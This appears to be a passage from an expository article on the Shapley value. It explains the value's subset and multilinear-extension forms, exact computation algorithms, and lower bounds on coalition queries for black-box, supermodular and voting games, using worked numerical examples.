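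The two glove traders would do better to agree with each other before they talk to the dealer. Then only two of the six orders remain possible, each glove trader gets about 1/2, and the dealer gets almost nothing. Faigle and Grabisch consider a process in which the dealer has probability p of reaching one of the traders alone first. The dealer's payment is then about p/2, which matches the Shapley value when p is 1/3, the dealer's chance of arriving second in a random order.

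Robert Aumann defended the value against a related example by Alvin Roth, in which two players would each get half by teaming up and less by dealing with a third. In Aumann's story, quoted by Faigle and Grabisch, the third player phones one of them with an offer. The player who answers realises that refusing is risky, because the third player may reach the other one first and leave him with nothing. So the preferred coalition may not form even if both its members want it. Aumann also pointed out that nobody abandons other accepted ideas in game theory, such as the core, because they have counterintuitive examples.

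Hart's survey treats the value as an assessment made in advance. The equal weights then reflect that we know the worths but nothing about who will talk to whom. If we know that the glove traders are friends, we should use that information, which the game leaves out. Hart and Kurz do so by letting players form unions before the bargaining starts. *Graph Value for Cooperative Games* considers coalitions, such as groups of friends, that can grow only along the links of a network. There the axioms usually allow a range of values, and choosing one requires specifying how likely each order is.

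These replies don't show that the value predicts real bargaining well. Hart's lecture offers some evidence from parliaments. One large party facing many small ones has a Shapley value above its share of the votes, while two large parties facing many small ones have values below theirs, and he reports that such patterns are common in practice. This supports the value as a rough guide to political power. It is weaker evidence of how three particular traders will divide their money, since they may know each other's plans.

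Narahari calls the value both descriptive and normative, but the objections do not affect both uses equally. A mediator who uses it to divide a sum fairly doesn't have to believe that anyone arrives at random. The random order keeps players from gaining an advantage from their position, much as people draw lots to decide who goes first. The mediator's harder question is whether the worths include everything relevant, such as earlier promises or unequal needs. In the glove example, paying the dealer almost nothing amounts to treating the dealer as always last to arrive. An agreement between the other two might explain why they could insist on this, but the mediator would still have to decide whether the agreement makes it fair.

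## How do n! orders become a sum over coalitions?

Averaging over arrival orders repeats most of the calculations. In the three-player game, A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 12 both times, because A's contribution depends only on who is already there, not on the order in which the others arrive. Ten players can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but each player can find only 512 different groups on arrival. So we can calculate a player's marginal contribution to each group once and multiply it by the number of orders in which the player finds that group.

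### Counting the orders behind each contribution

Take a player i and a coalition S that does not contain i, and write |S| for the number of players in S. The members of S are exactly i's predecessors when they all come first, then i, then everyone else. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the n − |S| − 1 players who follow i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Every sequence before i can go with every sequence after i, so S comes just before i in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing by n! gives the fraction of all orders, and the Shapley value becomes

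φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

This is the subset form of the value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining machine-learning predictions, uses the same argument to show that the subset and permutation forms agree. For A in the three-player game, the sum has four terms.

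| Already there when A arrives | Orders | Weight | A adds | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1/6 | 18 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 1/3 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | | 18 |

A's value is 12/3 + 18/6 + 18/6 + 24/3 = 18, the same as in the table of six orders. B's is 6/3 + 12/6 + 12/6 + 18/3 = 12, and C's is 0/3 + 6/6 + 6/6 + 12/3 = 6.

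The payments depend on the weights of the orders only through the total weight of the orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, for each S and i. This is why the unequal weights in the earlier four-player example left every payment unchanged. *Generalized Shapley Values by Simplicial Sampling* (von Hohenbalken and Levesque, 1978) describes equal chances for all coalitions of one size as equivalent to equal chances for all orders. The two assumptions lead to the same payments, but the four-player example shows that coalitions of one size can be equally likely when the orders are not.

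### A draw in two steps

The weights in the subset form add up to 1, since player i has exactly one set of predecessors in each order. We can also check this by coalition size. The other n − 1 players form (n − 1)! / (s! (n − s − 1)!) coalitions of size s, each with weight s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, so together these coalitions have weight (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. There are n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1, so the total is 1.

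The weight of a single coalition is therefore 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of its size. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) write it this way in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* and treat the weights as a probability distribution. To draw from this distribution, we first pick player i's position k in the order, with all n positions equally likely. We then pick the k − 1 predecessors from the other players, with all groups of that size equally likely. Player i's expected contribution to the group is φᵢ. In the three-player game, A comes second with probability 1/3, and B and C are equally likely to come first, so the coalitions {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6.

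The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. This is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each other player to decide whether they have already arrived, instead of drawing a random arrival order. The two sets of weights differ greatly even with ten players.

| Players already there | Coalitions of each size | Shapley weight of one coalition | Shapley weight of the size | Banzhaf weight of the size |
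|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 1/10 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 1/90 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 1/360 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 1/840 | 10% | 16.4% |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 1/1,260 | 10% | 24.6% |

In a ten-player game, the Shapley value gives a tenth of the weight to what a player earns alone and another tenth to what the player adds by joining last, although each is only one of 512 terms. The Banzhaf value gives almost half its weight to coalitions of four and five other players. A single middle-sized coalition has little influence on a Shapley value, but the middle sizes still matter because the 126 coalitions of four together count as much as what the player earns alone.

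### Arriving at a random time

Weber's line from 0 to 1 can also represent time, with each player arriving independently at a uniformly random moment. Two players arrive at the same moment with probability zero, and all the arrival times have the same distribution, so all n! orders are equally likely. In *Modified Power Indices for Indirect Voting*, Grofman, Lindner and Owen describe people who agree to meet at a set time but come early or late because of inaccurate watches and unforeseen delays. They point out that the times need not be uniform as long as they all follow the same continuous distribution. We can stretch or compress the time scale to make them uniform without changing the order of arrival.

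Now suppose that player i arrives at time t. Each other player is already there with probability t, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly the members of S are there is therefore t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − |S| − 1). Averaging over all the times at which i might arrive must give the weight from the subset form, since both are the probability that exactly S precedes i. So for a coalition of size s,

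∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^(n − s − 1) dt = s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

Mathematicians usually evaluate the left side, a Beta integral, by calculus, but counting orders also proves the identity. The chance that A arrives to find only B already there is ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The identity connects the subset form to a formula by the mathematician Guillermo Owen, whose proof rests on it, according to Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, turned a game into a function of n variables, one for each player, with each variable between 0 and 1:

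f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) × (the product of xⱼ for all j in S) × (the product of 1 − xⱼ for all j outside S), summed over all coalitions S.

This function is the multilinear extension of the game. Its value is the expected worth of a random coalition that each player j joins independently with probability xⱼ. If every probability is 0 or 1, f equals the worth of the coalition whose members have probability 1. So f matches the original game at the corners of an n-dimensional cube and extends it to the points between them. Owen called it multilinear because f changes at a constant rate when one variable changes and the others stay fixed.

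Because of this, the rate at which f grows with xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is f with xᵢ = 1 minus f with xᵢ = 0. That difference is what player i can expect to add to a random coalition of the others. If all the other probabilities equal t, it is what i can expect to add on arriving at time t. Averaging over t gives Owen's formula:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) dt

The integral follows the cube's main diagonal, from the corner where nobody is present to the corner where everyone is. At each point, the rates of all n players add up to the rate at which f(t, …, t) changes, so their integrals add up to f at the end minus f at the start, which is v(N) − 0. This is the continuous version of the earlier telescoping sum.

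In the three-player game, with a, b and c as the probabilities that A, B and C are present, the extension is

f(a, b, c) = 12a + 6b + 6ab + 6ac + 6bc.

The rate for A is 12 + 6b + 6c, which is 12 + 12t on the diagonal. A's expected contribution is therefore 12 if it arrives at the very start and 24 if it arrives at the very end, and the average over all arrival times is 18. The rates for B and C on the diagonal are 6 + 12t and 12t, with averages of 12 and 6.

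The numbers in this formula are the coefficients of the unanimity games, because the product ab, for example, is the probability that A and B are both present. For Malawski's strawberry growers, we can copy them from the earlier table:

f(a, b, c) = 900a + 600b + 800c + 300ab + 300ac + 600bc − 300abc.

A's rate on the diagonal is 900 + 600t − 300t², and its integral is 900 + 300 − 100 = 1,100 złoty, the same as before. The integral also gives the rule that the members of T share the coefficient c_T equally. A member of T adds c_T only if the other |T| − 1 members are already there, which has probability t^(|T| − 1) at time t, and the average of this probability over t is 1/|T|.

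Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) explain in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the Banzhaf value comes from the same function. It is the rate at t = 1/2, the midpoint of Weber's line. In the $100 game, a person adds the money only if exactly one of the other two is there, so the rate is 200t(1 − t) dollars. The Banzhaf value is therefore $50, while the Shapley value, which is the average rate over the whole interval, is $33.33.

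Grofman and colleagues also let players' arrival times follow different distributions. In their example, any two of three voters can win a vote, so the second to arrive is decisive, and each arrival time is drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the mean times are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the voters' expected payments are 0.323, 0.490 and 0.187, so the voter with the middle mean does best. If all three means are 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the payments are 0.369, 0.166 and 0.465. The third voter does best because their arrival time varies least, so they most often arrive between the other two. If the vote must be unanimous, the last to arrive is decisive. With the same distributions, the payments are then 0.316, 0.417 and 0.267, and the second voter does best because their arrival time varies most.

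Owen presented the extension partly as a help in computing the values of large games. The rate is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so a suitable weighted average of its values at about n/2 points gives the integral exactly. But finding the rate at even one point generally requires a sum over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players, so direct evaluation still takes exponential time, as Liu and colleagues note. For an election decided by many states, Grofman and colleagues avoid the sum and approximate the answer by treating the number of votes already cast at time t as normally distributed.

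### One pass over the coalitions

The subset form for one player uses 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, and each is the difference between two worths. Calculating the players' values separately would mean looking up every worth again for each player. Kolpaczki and colleagues rearrange the formula so that worths appear in it one by one, instead of in pairs:

φᵢ = Σ [ (|T| − 1)! (n − |T|)! / n! ] × v(T), over all coalitions T that contain i,
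minus Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × v(T), over all coalitions T that do not.

If i belongs to T, then v(T) is the worth just after i joins the other |T| − 1 members. If i does not belong to T, v(T) is the worth just before i joins. The weight on the first line is the one in Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, which sums only over coalitions that include i. Each worth now appears once in each player's formula, which leads to a direct algorithm.

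1. Start a running total of zero for each player. For each size t from 1 to n, calculate the member weight, (t − 1)! (n − t)! / n!, and, if t is less than n, the non-member weight, t! (n − t − 1)! / n!.
2. Go through the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions one at a time. Counting from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1 in binary covers them all, with each digit showing whether a particular player is in the coalition.
3. For each coalition T, request v(T) once. Add the member weight times v(T) to the total of every member, and subtract the non-member weight times v(T) from the total of everyone else.
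4. After the last coalition, the running totals are the players' Shapley values.

With three players, the coalitions that include the player being valued have weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for sizes one, two and three. The coalitions that exclude that player have weights 1/6 and 1/3 for sizes one and two.

| Coalition T | v(T) | Change in A's total | Change in B's total | Change in C's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
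| A | 12 | +4 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 6 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 24 | +4 | +4 | −8 |
| A and C | 18 | +3 | −6 | +3 |
| B and C | 12 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| A, B and C | 36 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Final total | | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Every row except the full group's adds up to zero. This holds for any number of players, because a smaller coalition adds as much to its members' totals as it takes from the other players' totals. The full group's row splits 36 equally. So the Shapley value is an equal split adjusted by transfers, in which every smaller coalition with a positive worth moves money from the players outside it to the players inside. Here the transfers take 6 from C, add 6 to A and leave B with an equal share. Because the transfers cancel out, a program's final totals must add up to v(N), which gives a way to check the program.

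The weights depend on the number of players but not on the game, so Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018) write the Shapley value as a fixed table of coefficients, with one row for each player and one column for each non-empty coalition, multiplied by the list of coalition worths. The table has 21 coefficients for three players and nearly 21 million for twenty. The algorithm calculates the coefficients as it needs them.

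The pass takes 2ⁿ − 1 value queries, each a request for the worth of one coalition, and about n × 2ⁿ additions and subtractions. Each worth can be discarded after use, so the pass stores only the n running totals and a short list of weights. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe a variant that first saves every worth and then computes the n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions. It needs the same number of queries and about as much arithmetic, but far more memory. At eight bytes per worth, the saved list takes 8.6 gigabytes for 30 players and 8.8 terabytes for 40.

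### Orders against coalitions

The table compares the number of arrival orders with the number of coalitions. The last column gives the time the one-pass algorithm needs for its queries at a million per second.

| Players, n | Arrival orders, n! | Coalitions, 2ⁿ | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 microseconds |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 microseconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
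| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | 1,073,741,824 | 18 minutes |
| 51 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ | about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 71 years |

With three players there are fewer orders than coalitions, but with four or more there are more orders. Adding a player doubles the number of coalitions but multiplies the number of orders by the new number of players. For twenty players, a program that processes a million orders or coalitions a second would need about 77,000 years to go through the orders and about one second to go through the coalitions.

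The whole reduction in work comes from not repeating lookups. A program that followed each order of ten players from start to finish would look up a coalition's worth more than 36 million times. There are only 1,023 nonempty coalitions, so it would look up each one's worth about 35,000 times on average.

The last row has 51 players to match the Electoral College, a voting game among the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. A method that exploits the voting rule computes that game's Shapley values much faster. For an arbitrary game of that size, the subset form is still far too slow, so the next step would be to look for a method that needs fewer coalitions.

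### When each worth is expensive

A million queries a second is realistic when a simple formula gives the worth, as in the glove market, but in other applications one query can be a long computation. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore argue for judging algorithms by how many worths they request rather than how many marginal contributions they evaluate, because a single worth can contribute to the values of all the players.

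Liu and colleagues consider a game in which the players are the input features of a machine-learning model, such as the age and income of a loan applicant. The worth of a set of features is the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on those features alone, so measuring the worth of each set takes a complete training run. If a run takes one minute, computing the exact Shapley values takes about 17 hours for ten features and two years for twenty. One of the three datasets in their experiments has 121 features.

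Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. The arithmetic for 20 features is trivial, so a limit this low reflects the computation needed to find the worth of each set of features. In the applications they survey, that worth may be a model's average prediction when many reference values stand in for the missing features. With 1,000 sets of reference values, 20 features require about a billion predictions.

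Mei and Lin, of JPMorgan Chase, apply the Shapley value to forecasts of bank losses. When this year's forecast differs from last year's, the bank wants to know how much of the difference comes from each input, such as the loan portfolio, the economic scenario or a new version of a model. The usual method is to replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and rerun the forecast after each change. This follows a single arrival order, and a different order can assign different amounts to the same inputs. In the corresponding game, the worth of a set of inputs is the change in the forecast when only those inputs have their new values. The bank already has the forecasts with all inputs old and all inputs new, so k inputs require 2ᵏ − 2 further runs, which is 30 for five inputs and 1,022 for ten. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing.

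Some of these runs may be impossible. If a new model needs data that last year's loan files don't contain, for example, the coalition that contains the new model but not the new files has no defined worth. Mei and Lin recommend combining such inputs into one player. This also halves the number of coalitions for every player it removes, but it hides how the combined inputs interact.

Mei and Lin also consider grouping the inputs and averaging only over the orders in which each group arrives together. With 20 inputs in five groups of four, this requires at most 1,152 different worths, compared with 1,048,576 for the Shapley value. The result is the Owen value, which is separate from Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension. Its payments still add up to the full change in the forecast but generally differ from the Shapley payments. They stress that the saving comes from adopting a different rule,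 which the bank has to justify by showing that the groups reflect real relationships among the inputs.

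## Could a cleverer method skip most of the coalitions?

The one-pass algorithm uses the worth of every non-empty coalition. A method that needed only a few thousand of them would be very useful when each worth takes a training run or a bank forecast. The length of a formula can't by itself rule out a faster method. The permutation form has n! terms, but grouping the equal ones gives the much shorter subset form, with 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each player. Even so, people often point to the formula as the reason no such method exists. For example, *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes exact computation as hard "because it requires evaluating an exponential number of subsets".

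### Two sums with n! terms

The best-known example comes from linear algebra. In an n × n matrix, which is a square grid of numbers, there are n! ways to choose one number from each row with no two in the same column. Multiplying the numbers in each choice gives n! products. The permanent of the matrix is the sum of these products. The determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half, according to a rule about the order of the columns.

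The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 5) gives two products, 2 × 5 = 10 and 1 × 4 = 4. Its permanent is their sum, 14, and its determinant is the first minus the second, 6.

Gaussian elimination finds the determinant without listing the products. It subtracts multiples of one row from the rows below until every number under the diagonal is zero, and then multiplies the numbers on the diagonal. In the example, subtracting twice the first row from the second leaves (2, 1) and (0, 3), and 2 × 3 is 6. According to *Optimizing and benchmarking the computation of the permanent of general matrices* (2025), elimination takes on the order of n³ steps. That is about 8,000 for a 20 × 20 matrix, whose determinant is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products.

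The same trick changes the permanent. Adding one row to another changes it by the permanent of a matrix with two identical rows, as Valiant (1979) explains in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*. In a determinant, the products from identical rows cancel in pairs, so the change is zero, but in a permanent they all have a plus sign and add up. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, 1) has permanent 4, so subtracting the first row twice lowers the permanent in the example by 8, from 14 to 6.

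Valiant proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete even if every number in the matrix is 0 or 1. Such a matrix can record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, and its permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. The class #P consists of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Counting the job assignments is therefore #P-complete, even though finding one takes only polynomial time.

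The best method Valiant knew for the permanent took about 2ⁿ steps. Curticapean's *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (2026) lowered the base from 2 to 2 − 10⁻⁴⁰, solving a problem from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. This is a theoretical advance, since it halves the number of steps only when the matrix has more than 10⁴⁰ rows. Nobody has proved that the permanent needs exponential time.

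Valiant knew of no two functions other than the permanent and the determinant with such similar formulas and apparently such different difficulty. He saw this as a warning to anyone who hopes to prove that a problem is hard from the form of its formula, because such a proof would have to distinguish these two functions, and counting terms is not enough to do that.

Some cooperative games have a shortcut, as the determinant does. Deng and Papadimitriou consider cities connected by highways, where a coalition's worth is the income from the roads between its members. They prove that each city's Shapley value is half the income from the roads that connect to it. Computing the values for a hundred cities uses at most 4,950 road incomes, whereas the subset form has 2⁹⁹ terms for each city.

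### One missing worth

In a black-box game, the only way to learn about it is to request the worths of coalitions one at a time. The bank forecasts that Mei and Lin describe come close to this, since analysts can't easily tell what a complicated forecasting model will produce without running it. A method for black-box games may choose each coalition based on earlier answers and do any amount of arithmetic between queries. It only has to find the exact Shapley value of one player, A, in every game with n players.

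Any such method must query all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions. The proof uses the version of the formula in which each worth appears once:

φ_A = Σ a_T × v(T), summed over all non-empty coalitions T.

The coefficient a_T is the member weight from the one-pass algorithm if A belongs to T, and minus the non-member weight if not. Both weights are products and quotients of factorials, which are never zero, so no coefficient is zero and changing any single worth changes A's value. The same is true of every other player, as Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues observe in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*.

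Suppose a method stops without querying some coalition T. Consider a second game with the same worths, except that T is worth 1 more. The method gets the same answers in both games, so it makes the same queries and returns the same number. But A's value differs between the games by a_T, so the method is wrong in at least one of them.

In the three-player game, a method might look up every worth except that of B and C together. A's value is 18 if this worth is 12, and 17 if it is 15. The other six worths are the same in both cases, so no calculation with them can determine whether A's value is 18 or 17.

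The one-pass algorithm finds every player's value with exactly this many queries, so finding one player's exact value takes as many queries as finding all n. Each query takes at least one step, so any exact method also takes exponential time.

Yang and colleagues prove that a method must query every relevant coalition if it has to report all the worths. A Shapley value is a single number, a weighted sum of those worths, and the same conclusion holds for it only because none of the coefficients is zero. When the n players' values are added together, every worth except v(N) cancels, so one query is enough to find the total.

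The difference between two players' values is an intermediate case. A coalition that contains both A and B, or neither, has the same coefficient in both formulas and drops out when we subtract. In the three-player game, the difference is

φ_A − φ_B = ½ [v(A) − v(B)] + ½ [v(A and C) − v(B and C)] = ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6.

This uses four of the seven worths. In general, the difference depends on all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that contain exactly one of the two players, or 524,288 for twenty players. So knowing A's value only cuts the number of worths needed to find B's by about half. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* lists other known relations between players' values, and all of them need exponentially many worths in a general game.

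### Methods that make random choices

A method that makes random choices might do better if we accept an occasional mistake. Suppose it must give A's exact value with probability at least 3/4 in every game.

Take any coalition T, keep the other worths fixed, and let T's worth be any one of a million different numbers. If a run never queries T, its answer is the same for all million numbers and is right for at most one of them. Such runs add at most one millionth to the method's chance of success, averaged over the numbers. To be right with probability at least 3/4, the method must query T with probability at least 3/4 minus one millionth. The same argument works with any larger set of numbers, so the probability of querying T must be at least 3/4.

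The same argument applies to every coalition, so the average number of queries is at least ¾(2ⁿ − 1), or about 786,000 for twenty players. Running the one-pass algorithm with probability 3/4 and otherwise giving an arbitrary answer achieves this minimum. So when the answer has to be exact, random choices save queries only in proportion to the chance of being wrong.

### Games with known structure

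The proof assumes that a method must work for every game. Someone who knows more about the game may need far fewer queries. Suppose twenty traders each hold one glove, left or right, and a matched pair sells for a dollar, but we don't know who holds which kind. We can query the first trader paired with each of the others. Each pair is worth a dollar if the gloves match and nothing otherwise, so 19 queries are enough to sort the traders into two sides. Shapley's recursion for the glove market then gives everyone's value.

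Yang and colleagues use knowledge of this kind to value the training data for machine-learning models. The players are the training examples, and a coalition's worth measures how well a model trained on those examples handles one test case. In some models, only a few nearby examples can affect the result. If we know that only ten particular examples matter, 1,023 queries are enough, whether the data contain a hundred examples or a million.

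Knowing only that a game is monotone or supermodular may not make any queries unnecessary, even though both conditions rule out many games and supermodularity often makes computation easier. A game is monotone if adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. It is supermodular if a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it.

In the game v(S) = |S|², a coalition's worth is the square of its size. A player who joins s others adds 2s + 1, so each extra member raises the next player's contribution by 2. If the worth of one coalition T changes by 1/2, up or down, each contribution changes by at most 1/2. Every contribution was at least 1, so the game is still monotone. Comparing what a player adds to a coalition with what they add to the same coalition plus one more member involves four coalitions, and T is at most one of them. The contribution therefore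 still rises by at least 1.5 with each extra member, so the game is still supermodular.

The earlier proof works with a change of 1/2 instead of 1. In this game, a method that is exact for all monotone supermodular games must query all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. The argument about random choices also still holds, because T's worth can change by any amount between −1/2 and 1/2.

The missing worth may make very little difference to the payments. With twenty players, each player's value in this game is 20. If T has ten members, changing its worth by 1/2 changes each value by 1/3,695,120, or about 0.0000003. The bound applies to computing exact values, not to how closely a sample can approximate them.

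But a tiny change can matter when deciding whether a value is zero. Liben-Nowell and colleagues show this with games that are supermodular but not monotone. In one version, twenty firms can join a venture for a fee of 1 each. A coalition of ten or fewer earns nothing, while a larger one earns 2 for each member beyond ten. All twenty earn 20 and pay 20 in fees, so every firm's value is zero.

Suppose, however, that one group of ten can earn 1. Its members then have slightly positive values and the other ten firms slightly negative ones. There are 184,756 groups of ten, and a method must query them all to rule out such a group. If it skips one, it can't determine whether a given firm should receive money, pay money or do neither.

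Liben-Nowell and colleagues contrast the Shapley value with the kernel, another way of dividing a group's earnings. The kernel balances the threats that players can make against each other by leaving with some of the others. Only each player's strongest threat against each other player matters, so at most 380 coalitions determine the kernel for twenty players. In supermodular games, an algorithm can find these coalitions in polynomial time without checking all the rest. A small change in the worth of another coalition usually leaves the kernel unchanged but always changes the Shapley value.

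### Games in which a coalition wins or loses

In many voting games every worth is 0 or 1, so a change of 1/2 is impossible. If the game is also monotone, one query can reveal many worths, because every coalition that contains a winning coalition also wins, and every coalition inside a losing one also loses. Methods can therefore skip some coalitions, but exponentially many remain.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove this with a committee of n members, where n is even. In a committee of twenty with one chosen member, i, coalitions of eleven or more win, coalitions of nine or fewer lose, and coalitions of ten win only if i is not in them. Adding i to a coalition never changes the result, so i's Shapley value is zero.

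If one of the winning coalitions of ten is changed to a losing one, the game is still monotone, because every smaller coalition loses and every larger one wins. But i now makes this coalition win by joining it, so i's value is 1/1,847,560. There are 92,378 coalitions of ten without i, and a method must query each of them to be sure that i's value is zero.

An exact value can require even more queries. Suppose that eleven votes pass a motion and every tie fails, so each of the twenty members has a value of 1/20. If any one coalition of ten could win its tie, every member's value would change by 1/1,847,560. A method must therefore query all 184,756 coalitions of ten. It must also query all 167,960 coalitions of eleven, since any one of them might lose without breaking monotonicity. These 352,716 queries are enough for this committee, because monotonicity then determines the worth of every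 other coalition. This saves about two thirds of the queries.

The number of coalitions with half the players still grows exponentially. When n is even, the most common of the n + 1 possible sizes is n/2, so at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) of the 2ⁿ coalitions have that size. The table shows the exact numbers and how long it would take to query that many coalitions at a million a second.

| Players, n | All non-empty coalitions | Coalitions of size n/2 | Time to query those of size n/2 |
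|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 | 0.2 seconds |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 38 hours |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3,700 years |

Making random choices helps a method only a little here. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove this with Yao's principle. A randomised method amounts to a random choice among deterministic methods. If every deterministic method does badly on average over some mixture of games, then so does the randomised method, and it must do badly on at least one of those games.

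For the committee, the mixture is the original game with probability 1/2, and otherwise a game in which one of the 92,378 coalitions, chosen at random, loses instead of winning. If a coalition was changed, a method that makes 1,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the method misses that coalition, it gets the same answers as in the original game. To have a 3/4 chance of being right about whether i's value is zero, a method needs at least 46,189 queries.

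*Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) applies the same approach to designing contracts with many agents. The proof again hides a special group among the groups that contain half the agents. In some cases, any method that makes polynomially many queries achieves only an exponentially small fraction of the best possible result.

### What counts as the input

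None of these bounds for black-box games depends on an unproved assumption. Liben-Nowell and colleagues note that theirs hold whether or not P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast method for finding them. A polynomial-time method for all of #P would make the permanent easy to compute, but black-box games would still need just as many queries, because faster calculation can't replace the information the queries provide.

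Conditional results are less secure, and a recent example is the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The hypothesis is that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method, which proves the hypothesis false.

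The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists results that relied on the hypothesis, including the result that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. He notes that these results may still be true but now need another proof.

The query bound measures time against the number of players, n. If the input is instead a table of all the worths, the one-pass algorithm is efficient relative to the table's length, because it does only about n additions and subtractions per entry. With twenty players, that is about 21 million operations for about a million entries.

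*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a similar example from machine learning. It uses classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, each described by a truth table that lists its output for every combination of m yes-or-no features. The features are again the players, and the worth of a set of features comes from the average output over all rows that match a particular input on those features.

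With m features, the table has 2ᵐ rows, and adding up the matching rows for every set takes 3ᵐ additions. For ten features, that is 59,049 additions for 1,024 rows. The number of additions is less than the square of the number of rows, so the calculation takes polynomial time in the length of the table. But it takes exponential time in the number of features, so it is practical only for classifiers with few features.

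The cost of an exact Shapley value therefore depends on how the game is presented. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) distinguishes black-box games from games given by a formula or a circuit (a network of simple logical operations). Anyone who has the formula can study it as well as calculate worths from it. The argument about a missing worth doesn't apply here, because two games that differ in a single worth must have different formulas.

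## Is it still hard when the game has a short description?

A weighted voting game gives each player a weight and sets a quota. A coalition earns 1 if its total weight is at least the quota, and 0 otherwise. The n weights and the quota are enough to describe the game. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, give an example with weights of 8, 7 and 2 and a quota of 9. Any two players reach the quota together and nobody reaches it alone, so this is Malkevitch's $100 game with a prize of 1. Each player's Shapley value is 1/3, even though one has four times the weight of another.

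Sixty weights are a short description, and anyone who has them can find the worth of any coalition by adding, so the query bound doesn't apply. If the Shapley value is still hard to compute, the difficulty must lie in the calculation.

In each arrival order, the total weight rises until one player's arrival makes it reach the quota. That player is pivotal and adds 1, and everyone else adds 0. A player's Shapley value is therefore the fraction of the n! orders in which that player is pivotal. Political scientists call this fraction the Shapley–Shubik index and use it to measure voting power.

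### Problems that ask how many

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. One example is the subset-sum problem, which involves deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the target 5, the answer is yes, and the subset {1, 4} proves it. Each problem in NP has a counting version, which involves counting its solutions. In this example there are two, {1, 4} and {2, 3}.

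A function f belongs to the counting class #P if f(x) is the number of candidate solutions for the input x that pass some fixed polynomial-time test, where the candidates are at most polynomially longer than x. The number of arrival orders in which a given voter is pivotal is such a function. Each candidate is an arrival order, and the test adds up the weights in that order until they reach the quota, then checks whether the given voter was the last one added. The Shapley value is this number divided by n!, where n is the number of voters. Because the value is generally a fraction and functions in #P take only whole-number values, the number of orders belongs to #P but the Shapley value itself does not.

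Counting the solutions to a problem also tells us whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. It can be much harder, as Valiant's result on job assignments shows.

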